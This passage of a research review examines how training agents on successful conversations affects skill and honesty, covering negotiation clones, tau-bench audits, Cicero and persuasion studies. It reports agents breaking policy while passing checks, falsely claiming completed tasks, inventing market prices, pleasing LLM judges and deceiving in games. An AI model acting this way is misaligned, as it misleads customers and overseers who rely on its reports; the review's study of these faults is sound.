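Three versions of a model with 9 billion parameters were fine-tuned to play the crewmates. The first imitated every crewmate decision from games the crewmates had won. The second imitated only votes against an actual imposter, whether or not the crewmates won. The third learned from both sets. Each version played 16 games against each of three imposter models.

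| Training data | Win rate against Qwen3.5-9B | Win rate against Qwen3.5-27B | Win rate against Qwen3.6-27B | Imposters voted out, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 13% | 13% | 25% |
| All decisions from won games | 56% | 50% | 38% | 22% |
| Correct votes only | 31% | 25% | 13% | 33% |
| Both | 50% | 38% | 25% | 27% |

Crewmates trained to imitate won games won 23 of 48 games, up from 8, but caught slightly fewer imposters than before. Ahn and colleagues found that these crewmates won mainly by finishing their tasks. The label had selected for that real skill, but the researchers wanted the crewmates to detect deception. Crewmates trained to imitate correct votes got better at detecting deception from about a sixth as many examples, although they won only 11 games. Each pairing played only 16 games, so the individual percentages are rough.

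The researchers can select correct votes because they know everyone's role. In a bargaining study, they could similarly compare each offer the buyer refused with the lowest price the seller would have taken.

### Finding the turns that mattered

Most conversations have no hidden answer to check against. Researchers then often ask a language model which turns mattered.

*SDPO* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2025) starts with an agent trained to imitate GPT-4-turbo and improves it by going back to earlier points in its weaker conversations. In one SOTOPIA role-play, Isabelle wants to persuade Amara to go camping. She suggests a campsite closer to town, but Amara still objects and they book a hotel. Isabelle's goal score is 2 out of 10.

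1. GPT-4o finds the turn where the conversation went wrong, here the suggestion of a closer campsite.
2. The clone restarts from just before that turn and plays out five new endings. In the best one, Isabelle accepts a day in the park and proposes a single, easy night of camping later, which scores 6.
3. GPT-4o selects the part of the new ending that made the difference, and the researchers pair it with an equally long part of the original.

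Training then raises the probability of the better part relative to the worse one. The loss for one pair is

> −log σ( β Σ [ log(π(y⁺) ÷ π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) ÷ π₀(y⁻)) ] )

where y⁺ and y⁻ are the agent's turns at the same position in the better and worse parts, π is the model in training and π₀ the model before this stage. Each probability depends on the conversation up to that turn. The constant β sets how strongly the pair counts, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

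Kong and colleagues rewind to the mistake because, if two conversations both start from scratch, the counterpart may behave differently in each, and the better score may have little to do with the agent. Rewinding leaves less room for such differences. The table gives average goal scores in SOTOPIA after different kinds of further training.

| Further training of the clone | Talking to a copy of itself | Talking to GPT-4o |
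|---|---|---|
| None | 7.81 | 7.53 |
| Imitating the better conversations | 7.76 | 7.65 |
| Comparing single turns | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| Comparing whole conversations | 8.29 | 8.02 |
| Comparing selected parts | 8.56 | 8.13 |

Imitating the better conversations made almost no difference. The whole-conversation method had better examples to learn from, because conversations played from scratch scored slightly higher than rewound ones (8.78 against 8.62 for the best of five). It still produced a weaker agent, as one would expect if some of those high scores were due to the counterpart. The selection is imprecise, though, because the part taken from the worse conversation can include harmless turns or miss some of the mistakes.

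*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) instead gives every turn its own reward. Once a conversation is over, GPT-4o rates each turn's contribution to it from 0 to 1, and the turn's reward is this rating multiplied by the conversation's goal score. If the goal score is 9, a decisive proposal rated 1 gets a reward of 9 and a pleasantry rated 0.2 gets 1.8. An equally good proposal in a conversation that scored 3 gets a reward of 3, so sensible turns in failed conversations still get some credit, but less. A second model learns to predict each turn's reward from the conversation up to that point and supplies the rewards during reinforcement learning.

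One experiment compared several ways of dividing credit among the turns of a conversation, starting each time from a model trained to imitate GPT-4o that scored 6.76 on SOTOPIA's hard tasks. Reinforcement learning that gave every turn the full goal score lowered the result to 5.61. Rating each turn's contribution to the goal instead raised it to 7.21, and adding ratings for building the relationship and gaining information raised it further, to 7.81. When GPT-4o had to rate each turn without seeing how the conversation continued, the result was only 6.69.

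A high rating still doesn't mean a turn was honest. Yu and colleagues give the example of a misleading claim that gets a negotiator a better deal. Tabacof and Joglekar avoid rewards for single turns. Such rewards need either a judge or a rule about when to concede, and both build in assumptions about strategy, which the agent is supposed to learn for itself.

### Right results that break the rules

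Some faults leave the outcome unchanged, so even a fair comparison of outcomes misses them. The clearest evidence comes from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return an order, and the agent has to follow the company's written policy. A run succeeds if the company's database ends up in the correct state (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). According to *CXBench* (2026), τ-bench's creators noted that an agent can reach that state by breaking policy, for example by processing a return the customer hasn't confirmed.

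Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often this happens. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and retail tasks, four times each. GPT-5 then checked the transcripts for six kinds of fault:

- ignoring the customer's stated wishes
- leaving a question unanswered
- breaking the policy
- misstating the policy
- misreporting data such as prices or dates
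- claiming to have done something the agent hadn't done

Between 27 and 78% of the successes contained at least one of these faults. Depending on the model and domain, the agents succeeded in all four attempts on 18 to 58% of the tasks, but on 2 to 24% when only successes without a fault were counted. Cao and colleagues also read 131 cases themselves and found that some successes were due to chance in how the simulated customer behaved. The percentages depend on the judgement of GPT-5, which was also one of the agents under test.

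*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower test that relies less on a model's judgment. It looked for agents that changed a booking without first looking up the facts the policy requires. For example, suppose an airline allows cancellation within 24 hours, and a customer asks to cancel a flight they say they booked this morning. The agent should look up the booking date, but sometimes it takes the customer's word. If the customer is telling the truth, the database still ends up as it should.

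This happened in 8 to 17% of the airline runs in which an agent changed a booking, depending on the model. The rate is lower than in the other audit partly because Rabinovich and colleagues ignored anything the agents told customers. An agent trained to imitate these runs would learn to skip the check, and a dishonest customer could take advantage of that.

Weaker agents can violate policy in most of their runs. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports at least one policy violation in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and in 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B on a newer version of the benchmark. These counts include failed runs, so they don't show how many violations a filter would let through.

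The audits tested existing agents and did not train clones on the successful runs. But by the filtering formula, a breach that has no effect on success is as common after filtering as before, and one that makes success more likely becomes more common. The obvious fix is to keep only the runs that succeed and follow the rules, but this leaves less data. If 600 of 1,000 runs succeed and half of those contain a breach, 300 remain.

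Some rules can be checked automatically. Rabinovich and colleagues use a system that turns a written policy into short programs, which can block a forbidden change before it happens or find skipped checks afterwards. In the negotiation over the $275 item, a similar check could compare every price the buyer cites with the information the buyer had, and would flag the invented $180.

### Pleasing the judge

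When the outcome can't be checked against a price or database, the label usually comes from an LLM judge, and filtering then also selects for features that the judge scores highly. Suppose 40% of conversations end with a warm summary of what the two sides agreed. The summaries don't affect how well either side does, but the judge passes 50% of the conversations that have one and 30% of the rest. Filtering raises the share with a summary from 40% to 53%. If the same judge scores a clone trained on the filtered conversations, the clone will appear to have improved.

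An agent's own account of its success can mislead a judge too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 1,730 failed runs by eight families of models on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The agent claimed to have completed a task when the database showed it had not in 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs, but in only 3% of the failed telecom runs. A judge that read only the conversation could easily give these runs a good label, and the clone would learn to announce success whether or not it had done the work.

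Human ratings show how much a judge's preferences can inflate apparent progress. In SOTOPIA-π, GPT-4 overrated the clones more than it did the untrained model. Yu and colleagues had both GPT-4o and people score three of their agents.

| Agent | GPT-4o's goal score | Human goal score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the SOTOPIA-π method | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Turn-level rewards for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
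| Turn-level rewards for goal, relationship and information | 7.81 | 5.89 |

GPT-4o and the human raters ranked the agents in the same order, but adding the relationship and information rewards raised GPT-4o's scores by 0.60 points and the human raters' scores by only 0.09. Yu and colleagues argue that their agent did not simply learn to exploit the judge, because it also improved according to other judge models and with different conversation partners. Those results make it unlikely that a quirk of GPT-4o explains the whole gain, but they don't rule out a preference that language models share. A researcher can detect such a preference only with human raters or with results that don't depend on anyone's opinion.

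## Faults copied from negotiators and players

An agent trained by imitation can pick up faults even when the labels are correct, because it reproduces the mix of turns that its demonstrators took. To tell which faults come from imitation, researchers have to examine a model before imitation, after it, and again after any later training. They seldom do, so they can easily blame imitation for habits that later training introduced.

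### Giving in too soon

In 2017, Lewis and colleagues found that agents trained only to imitate people were too willing to compromise. In negotiations with people that ended in a deal, such an agent averaged 6.2 points out of 10, while the person averaged 7.6. The people it was trained to imitate had compromised less. Among themselves, they averaged 6.0 points and reached a deal in 80% of conversations, which is about 7.5 points per deal if failed talks count as zero.

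Part of the softness probably came from how the agent chose its words. People can accept an offer in only a few ways but can word a counteroffer in many, so a given acceptance tends to be more probable than any given counteroffer. Suppose people accept 40% of the time, always starting with "Deal", and otherwise start a counteroffer with one of 12 equally common words. At temperature 1, the agent would also accept 40% of the time. But Lewis and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.5, which favours likelier words and in this example would raise acceptances to 84%.

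Lewis and colleagues tried two ways of making the agents tougher, reinforcement learning and planning. In planning, the agent drafted 10 possible messages at each turn, simulated five endings for each, and sent the message with the best average result. The table shows how the agents did against people, with failed talks counted as zero.

| Agent | Agent's score | Person's score | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
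| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The tougher agents got better terms but lost more deals. They tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, and people often preferred no deal to giving in.

The best-known finding from this work is that the agents learned to deceive by feigning interest in worthless items. In the published example, the four books and the ball are worth nothing to the agent, so it needs only the two hats. It offers the ball in exchange for everything else. The person refuses, saying the ball won't give them anything, although it is worth 2 points to them. The agent then asks for only the hats and gets them, earning the maximum score.

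The agent in this example used reinforcement learning and planning, so the example is not evidence of deception learned by imitation. Lewis and colleagues report numerous similar cases but don't count them separately for each agent. They note that the workers in their data were generally honest, so an agent that only imitates them would give a deceptive message a low probability. Planning can select such a message from the drafts because it leads to a high score. The example is also mild, since asking for more than one needs is ordinary bargaining and the agent never claimed to value the books.

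Another habit seems to have come from both imitation and the pursuit of points. Agents with both additions sometimes frustrated people by starting a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then making a counteroffer. In the recordings, messages that start this way usually come at the end, and the other person rarely bargains further. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agents learned this pattern and used the phrase to get their counteroffers accepted.

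### Repeating pointless actions

People's actions can be useless as well as dishonest. *Don't Copy the Teacher* (Min, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) studied recordings of people doing chores in simulated homes. One person, the commander, sets a task, such as making coffee in a clean mug. The other, the driver, asks questions, moves around and handles objects. Drivers also explored or played about. One picked up a knife, looked up and down, and put it back, although nobody had asked for this and it did not help with the task.

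Min and colleagues counted how often drivers immediately undid an action, mostly by putting something down and picking it up again. They then looked for the same behaviour in three AI systems. ET was a clone that imitated the drivers' individual actions, while Symbiote and FILM planned at a higher level. FILM, for example, turned the conversation into a list of subtasks. The table gives the share of sessions with each fault, in rooms that did not appear in training.

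| Fault | People | ET | Symbiote | FILM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing an action at once | 30.6% | 48.1% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Handling an unrelated object | 13.6% | 20.3% | 30.6% | 12.1% |

The rates of undoing an action were similar in familiar rooms, at 30.1% for people and 46.2% for ET. The clone undid actions more often than its demonstrators did. It also tended to repeat the same useless actions ten times or more. A driver who puts down a mug and picks it up again may be checking something or just bored, and soon moves on. The clone copies the action without the reason for it, and each repetition brings it back to almost the same situation, where the same action is likely again.

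One of the tests rewarded such copying by requiring an agent to make the same changes to the home that the driver had made. An agent could therefore fail for leaving a coffee machine on when the driver had switched it off for no reason. When Min and colleagues instead gave the systems the whole conversation and judged them on whether they completed the task, ET succeeded in 0.5% of cases in new rooms and FILM in 2.9%.

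Min and colleagues conclude that researchers should avoid imitation learning for such tasks. Their evidence doesn't justify that advice, because the systems differ in many ways besides how closely they imitate. Symbiote rarely undid its own actions, but it handled unrelated objects more than twice as often as people did.

In *Refine and Imitate*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2020) built an agent that asks people to donate to the charity Save the Children. They observed that models trained only by imitation tend to repeat sentences that are common in the training data, usually word for word. Such a model might thank someone for a donation they have just refused to make. Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to discourage repetition and contradiction, but 9.0% of the final model's draft replies still repeated something and 6.6% contradicted the conversation. A filter removed these drafts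 before the agent chose a reply.

### A bargaining model before and after imitation

The most detailed evidence on inherited faults comes from Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, who inspected the conversations of a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning. They don't name the demonstrator for their Craigslist clone, but in a related experiment on four games it was GPT-5.2, a much larger OpenAI model. They don't mention filtering conversations by outcome, so their results are evidence about imitation itself rather than about selecting winners.

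The related experiment shows how much skill a clone can learn from GPT-5.2. In one of its games, Job Interview, a worker and a recruiter negotiate salary, weekly holidays, position, workplace and company. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Game | Before training | Clone | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 0.589 | 0.580 | 0.655 |
| CaSiNo | 0.454 | 0.492 | 0.475 |
| Craigslist | 0.295 | 0.445 | 0.511 |
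| Job Interview | 0.476 | 0.482 | 0.626 |
| Average | 0.454 | 0.500 | 0.567 |

On average, imitation closed about 41% of the gap to GPT-5.2. Four fifths of the improvement came from Craigslist, but the trained model did slightly worse than the untrained one at Deal or No Deal.

The clone did better when the demonstrations also included GPT-5.2's reasoning about what the counterpart wanted and how it would respond. The average score rose to 0.546, which closed about 81% of the gap. Instructing the untrained model to reason this way lowered its score to 0.353. Trained models that better predicted the counterpart's next action tended to negotiate better, but knowing what the counterpart wanted made little difference.

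On Craigslist, imitation changed the buyer's opening offers the most. The clone opened below its own target in 71% of negotiations, compared with 3% for the untrained buyer. Hua and colleagues express each offer relative to the gap between target and listing price, so the table converts their averages into dollars for the item listed at $275 with a target of $209.

| Stage | First offer | Second offer | Third offer | Fourth offer |
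|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 |
| After imitation | $129 | $189 | $204 | $205 |
| After reinforcement learning | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 |

The clone also mentioned its target in only 1.0% of its messages, compared with 52.7% for the untrained buyer. Mentioning the target gave the seller little reason to go any lower.

But the clone also cited market prices more often. References to the market or to comparable items rose from 3.7% of messages to 29.6%. The scenarios contain no prices of comparable items, and Hua and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the model made some of these references up. This is close to what the hypothetical buyer does when he invents a price of $180.

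Hua and colleagues don't say how many of the references were false. Some may have been vague remarks about a price being too high for the market. They also give no figure for the demonstrations, so we can't tell whether the clone invented prices as often as its demonstrator. If the demonstrator bargained in the same scenarios, it had no comparable prices either. In that case the clone copied a habit of making prices up, rather than repeating honest statements whose basis was missing from the log.

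### Faults that imitation made worse

In CaSiNo, the game about camping supplies, imitation training raised the share of games in which the model gave away too much from 17.3% to 29.4%. In one example from before training, the model asked for all three food packages, then settled for one after a single refusal. Hua and colleagues suggest that imitation can teach a model to be agreeable without teaching it how much to give up.

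In the related experiment, however, the clone's average score went up. If Hua and colleagues inspected a similar clone, it must have done better in its other games, and the average would not have shown the growing number of bad deals.

In Deal or No Deal, the untrained model already tended to propose almost the same split repeatedly until the counterpart walked away. Hua and colleagues report that it did this more after imitation training, but they give no rate. In Job Interview, they found that imitation training made the model worse at holding on to its highest-priority terms, such as its preferred workplace.

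They also counted polite messages and firm ones, meaning messages with phrases such as "final offer" or "non-negotiable". Each table cell gives the rates before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning.

| Game | Polite messages | Firm messages |
|---|---|---|
| CaSiNo | 16% → 10% → 59% | 1% → 4% → 11% |
| Deal or No Deal | 8% → 15% → 36% | 2% → 23% → 2% |
| Craigslist | 53% → 15% → 51% | 3% → 3% → 23% |
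| Job Interview | 35% → 12% → 40% | 2% → 7% → 43% |

Imitation made the model less polite in three of the four games. One of these was CaSiNo, where the clone more often gave away too much than the model had before imitation, so a model can make more accommodating offers while becoming less polite. In Deal or No Deal, the clone used firm language far more often, which fits its tendency to repeat the same proposal. A researcher who judged these clones by their tone could easily misread how they bargained.

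### What reinforcement learning changed

On Craigslist, the reinforcement learning started from the clone, so comparing the two buyers shows how it changed the clone's habits. It strengthened the habit of opening low, and 78% of negotiations now started below the target. It also made the buyer concede more slowly, in smaller steps, whereas the clone had made most of its concession between its first and second offers.

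Hua and colleagues compare two negotiations over an item listed at $275. The untrained buyer opened at its $209 target and paid the full $275. The final buyer offered $150, then $165, refused $250 and settled at $190.

Reinforcement learning also restored most of the politeness that the clone had lost. It made firm language more common too, but the size of the increase is uncertain because Hua and colleagues give both 13.3% and 23% for the final buyer. Firm language can be a bluff, since a buyer who calls $165 a final offer may raise it on the next turn. Hua and colleagues count such phrases whether or not the buyer kept to them.

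Hua and colleagues describe a shift from market comparisons towards firm language but don't report how often the final buyer cited the market. We therefore don't know whether reinforcement learning reduced the inventions. The reward depended only on the final price, so it didn't directly penalise them.

In CaSiNo and Deal or No Deal, reinforcement learning started from the untrained model instead. The resulting CaSiNo model gave away too much in 13.6% of games, less than half the clone's rate. In Deal or No Deal, 0.5% of games ended without a deal, compared with 4.5% for the clone, and the model scored nothing in 2.5%, compared with 4.7%. A model can therefore learn by reinforcement without acquiring the clone's faults, but these runs didn't test whether reinforcement learning would remove the faults from a clone that already has them.

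### Training Cicero on players who lie

If the demonstrators lie, a developer can keep the lies in the training data and change what the clone learns from them. Meta did this with Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private pairs and then submit their moves at the same time. Their promises aren't binding, and players commonly lie.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, an agent whose language model was trained on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games between people. A separate planner, developed partly through reinforcement learning, chooses Cicero's moves. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero averaged more than twice the score of its human opponents.

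Plain imitation would have taught the model to lie when its demonstrators did. Suppose England writes "I'll support you into Holland" and then attacks. A model that learns from this message together with England's actual moves learns that a player who plans to attack promises support. Bakhtin and colleagues instead paired each message with the moves that it implied, called its intent. The same message then teaches the model that a player who plans to give support promises it. They did this in four steps:

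1. They trained one model to predict two players' moves from their conversation, using only turns that seemed truthful.
2. This model labelled every message with the moves it implied. To make the prediction follow the message, they added two invented messages to the conversation in which both players confirmed that they had entered their orders.
3. The dialogue model learned to produce each recorded message from the conversation, the state of the board and this label.
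4. In a real game, the planner supplies the moves Cicero actually intends to make, and the dialogue model writes a message to match.

Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain how they chose the truthful turns for the first step. They used a dialogue model to estimate how likely one player was to accuse another of lying at the start of the next turn. The lie score of a turn was

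> the maximum, over pairs of players i and j, of Σ P(i sends m to j | the next turn's board and this turn's messages)

where m runs over a list of accusations such as "you lied to me last turn". They removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. This method can only catch lies that a victim would notice and complain about, and 5% was a fixed cut-off rather than an estimate of how often players lied.

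The turns were removed only from the first step. The dialogue model still learned from their messages, but with labels that matched what the liars had said. On a small set of messages that the researchers labelled by hand, the method identified the implied moves correctly 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method. Experts judged the dialogue model in 126 game situations. They found that 93% of messages from the model with these labels fitted the planned moves, compared with 83% for a model that saw the board but no labels.

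Cicero still inherited other habits from the players it was trained on. Brown and colleagues noticed that it overused masculine pronouns when it talked about other players. When they searched the training messages for a set of common pronouns, 75% of the matches were masculine and 1% feminine. They also used a form of outcome-conditioned training, in which each example included the player's rating, in five bands. During play they set the rating to the highest band so that Cicero would imitate the better players.

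### How honest Cicero was

Even with a perfect dialogue model, the intents only guarantee that a message fits Cicero's plan at the moment it is sent. Cicero replans every time it sends or receives a message, and it plays the latest plan. The planner slightly favours moves that fit the conversation so far, but otherwise it chooses the moves it expects to give the best result. Cicero can therefore make a promise that matches its plan, change the plan a minute later and break the promise without telling anyone.

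Bakhtin and colleagues also filtered Cicero's messages before sending them. One filter caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the planned moves in a test. Another blocked messages that would hurt Cicero's prospects, for example by revealing an attack to its victim. This filter makes Cicero more likely to keep quiet about a hostile plan, which can mislead another player even if Cicero says nothing false.

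The designers describe Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the players it talks to, though they acknowledge that some of its messages contradicted its plans. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, went further in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie*, saying that Cicero plays better when it doesn't lie and that the language model had to overcome the amount of lying in its training data. Posting as MetaAI_Official in an online discussion, he added that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident.

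*AI Deception* (2023) disputes this account with messages from Cicero's games. In one game, Cicero played France and conspired with Germany to trick England. The paper calls this premeditated deception because Cicero made a commitment it never meant to keep. In another case, Cicero broke an agreement by attacking Russia. The paper also accuses it of outright lies. These examples show that Cicero deceived players, but the authors chose them, so they don't show how often it happened. A broken promise alone also doesn't show whether Cicero planned to break it, changed its plan or wrote a message that didn't match its plan.

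*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Cicero broke its promises. The researchers ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero and knew that some opponents were programs. They used a language tool to extract the moves promised in each message, then compared these with the moves the sender made. By this measure, Cicero broke a promise in 0.76% of its messages to people. People broke one in 1.2% of messages to Cicero and 1.5% of messages to one another.

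On these figures, Cicero broke commitments about half as often as people did. But when the researchers checked a sample, only 51% of the broken commitments the tool flagged were real, and the tool missed 29% of the real ones. The comparison is reliable only if the tool makes similar mistakes with Cicero's messages and with people's. The tool also counts an honest change of plan as a broken commitment if the player doesn't announce it.

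The players had the opposite impression, marking 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero as lies but only 7.1% of those from other people. But their judgement was poor. Of the 162 messages from other people that they marked as lies, the senders had admitted lying in only five. People also lied more to Cicero than to each other. By their own account, they lied in 273 messages to Cicero, about 5% of those they sent it, and in 45 messages to other people, about 2%.

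*AI Deception* argues that repeated deception helped Cicero win one game by a wide margin. Wongkamjan and colleagues give some reason to doubt that its messages mattered so much. They ran 180 games between copies of Cicero in which some copies communicated normally, some sent only messages about moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The best form of communication gained a player only about 0.2 more supply centres, the territories that decide the game, than random messages did. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. People may respond to messages more than copies of Cicero do. But Cicero also won 20 of the 24 games with people, although it was only about half as successful as the human players at persuading people to change their moves.

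Relabelling cannot correct a lie about what a third player said or why someone attacked, because intents describe only the moves of the sender and the recipient. The dialogue model learned from messages containing these lies just as it would in ordinary imitation. Wongkamjan and colleagues checked only promised moves, so their low figure for Cicero doesn't measure how often it repeated these other lies.

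## Whether selecting winners increases deception

Cicero's developers relabelled their players' lies so that the model would not learn to lie, but developers who simply train on successful conversations do not relabel lies. According to the odds formula, selecting successful conversations makes deception more common only if deceivers succeed more often than honest speakers.

Researchers have measured deception or accuracy before and after such training in several settings, with conflicting results. Misconduct mostly rose in models that wrote sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. A model trained on hidden-role games told fewer outright lies but accused innocent players more often. Models trained on persuasive political conversations made more accurate claims than before.

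### Messages chosen by a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience's approval. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source. Each output was a single message, so the results bear on selection by outcome but not on how deception develops over several turns.

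For each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated 20 audience members with different personalities, who each picked a favourite. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the version most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. This method is called rejection fine-tuning. They also tried an extension called text feedback, which trains the model to predict the audience's comments as well.

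GPT-4o then checked the messages that each model wrote for 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. The table shows the share that GPT-4o flagged before and after rejection fine-tuning.

| What GPT-4o looked for | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.43% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.69% → 30.01% | 23.02% → 24.45% |
| Disinformation in speeches | 5.70% → 6.97% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
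| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% → 3.97% | 7.78% → 6.64% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% → 1.69% | 0.98% → 1.24% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but most of the increases are small. Qwen's rate of misrepresentation grew by more than half, but that is a change from about 9 flagged pitches to 15, which chance alone could easily produce. If the messages are independent, only the increase in disinformation in Qwen's posts is clearly larger than chance would explain. The consistent direction is still some evidence of a real effect.

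A message counts as "disinformation" here only if it contains numbers or other quantitative claims that are missing from the source. This check would flag a harmless invented figure and miss a false statement that makes no quantitative claim. Populist language, the most common of the five, is not necessarily deceptive.

The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* gives more striking figures, but some of its pairings mix results from different models or methods. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales increase comes from rejection fine-tuning and the rise in deception from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes after text feedback with Qwen's increases in disinformation (22.3%) and populism (12.5%) after rejection fine-tuning.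 Qwen's own gain in votes with that method was 2.4%. The social media figures all come from the same model and method, Qwen with text feedback.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again beat their untrained versions in all three tasks, but this time only five of the ten rates rose after rejection fine-tuning. Misrepresentation and populist language increased in both models, while disinformation in posts fell by 12% in Qwen and 25% in Llama. El and Zou suggest that exaggeration and populism appeal to most people, whereas the appeal of other misconduct depends more on the audience.

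Some of the variation is probably noise. The untrained models had not learned from either audience, so their rates should have been about the same in both experiments. Yet disinformation appeared in 1.66% of the untrained Qwen's posts in one experiment and 2.70% in the other. For the untrained Llama, the rates were 7.78% and 5.86%. These differences are about as large as most of the changes that followed training.

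### Winning turns from hidden-role games

He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon trained Qwen3-4B to imitate three stronger models, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B. Each of these demonstrators played 54 games of Werewolf, 54 of Undercover and 54 of Insider, half of them on the side that has to hide. In Insider, one player secretly knows the word the others are trying to guess, and the others must then identify that player. They trained Qwen3-4B only on the 292 of these 486 games that the demonstrators won, so the data included deception that had worked, or at least had not prevented a win.

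Imitation raised the model's win rate against Gemma-3-27B from 33.3% to 56.7% on the three training games, but barely changed it on three other hidden-role games, from 38.6% to 39.7%. Outcome-based reinforcement learning then raised the win rate to 81.1% on the training games and 54.4% on the others after 180 updates.

To see how the model deceived, He and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the games, along with every player's role and private information, and had it label what the model's players said in public. They did not tell it which version of the model had played. The researchers read 16 of its labels for framing and white lies and agreed with all of them.

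They also tested the model outside the games, on scenarios from *AI-LieDar* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) in which an agent has a goal and knows a damaging fact that the other party does not. For example, an agent representing a health department has to win support for a flu vaccine that it knows does not work and often causes heart problems. The other party, also played by a model, asks directly about the vaccine's effectiveness and side effects. A truthful agent discloses everything relevant. An agent that hides the fact or dodges the question tells a partial lie, and one that contradicts what it knows commits falsification.

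The table shows results from both tests. The first three rows give the share of speeches by the model's hidden players, and the last three give the share of 290 *AI-LieDar* dialogues.

| Behaviour | Before training | After imitation | After 180 RL updates | After 240 RL updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a known falsehood | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Accusing a player known to be innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
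| Telling a white lie | 7% | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| Falsification outside the games | 62.1% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 30.8% |
| Partial lies outside the games | 22.4% | 27.2% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| Truthful answers outside the games | 15.5% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 23.9% |

Although the model had learned to imitate successful deceivers, it told fewer outright lies in both tests after imitation. It also framed innocent players more often and told slightly more white lies, such as pretending to agree with someone. Whether the model became more deceptive in the games therefore depends on which behaviour one counts.

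The improvement outside the games is clearer. In one dialogue, the untrained model denied knowing of any problem with a product, whereas the clone disclosed a faulty zipper. The clone's replies were about half as long, which left less room for false statements, but length cannot explain the whole change. A short reply that omits the damaging fact counts as a partial lie, and the share of fully truthful dialogues still rose by 11 percentage points.

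Reinforcement learning continued the decline in outright lies but did not make the model more truthful. In the games, the model accused innocent players more and more often. Outside the games, partial lies replaced falsification. He and colleagues explain the shift in the games by noting that other players can use the game's record to disprove a false claim about a vote, but not a suspicion.

The model's deception also seems to have been tailored to its training opponent, Gemma-3-27B. After 180 updates, its hidden players won 74.4% of games against Gemma, up from 51.9% after imitation. Their win rate against Qwen3.8-27B, which the model had never faced, stayed at 37.5%. Imitation had helped more broadly, raising the win rate against Qwen from 26.7% to 37.5%.

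### Persuasive conversations with real people

Real people can also supply the outcome label. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), language models argued for positions on political issues in conversations with British adults. Almost 77,000 people took part across three studies. Each person rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted two to ten turns.

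To train models on the most persuasive conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues first discarded those of the weakest persuaders. They then predicted each person's final opinion from their initial opinion, the issue, their demographics and several other attributes, and kept the quarter of conversations in which opinion moved furthest beyond the prediction. This avoids selecting a conversation just because the person was easy to persuade, as long as that can be predicted from the recorded attributes. They fine-tuned two Llama models, with 8 and 405 billion parameters, on 9,270 of these conversations.

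They also tried a method that selects replies while the model is in use. At each turn, the Llama model generated 12 possible replies. A version of GPT-4o, trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion, then picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. Like outcome filtering, this method selects for success, but it involves no imitation.

The table shows how each method changed persuasion and accuracy for the two Llama models combined. Before either kind of training, the models moved opinions by 7.3 points on average.

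| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 percentage points |
| Sending the most persuasive of 12 replies | +2.32 points | −2.22 percentage points |

Selecting replies made the models more persuasive but less accurate, whereas imitation improved only their accuracy. Reply selection made models that OpenAI and xAI had already trained extensively only 0.63 points more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that such models write more similar replies, which leaves less to choose between.

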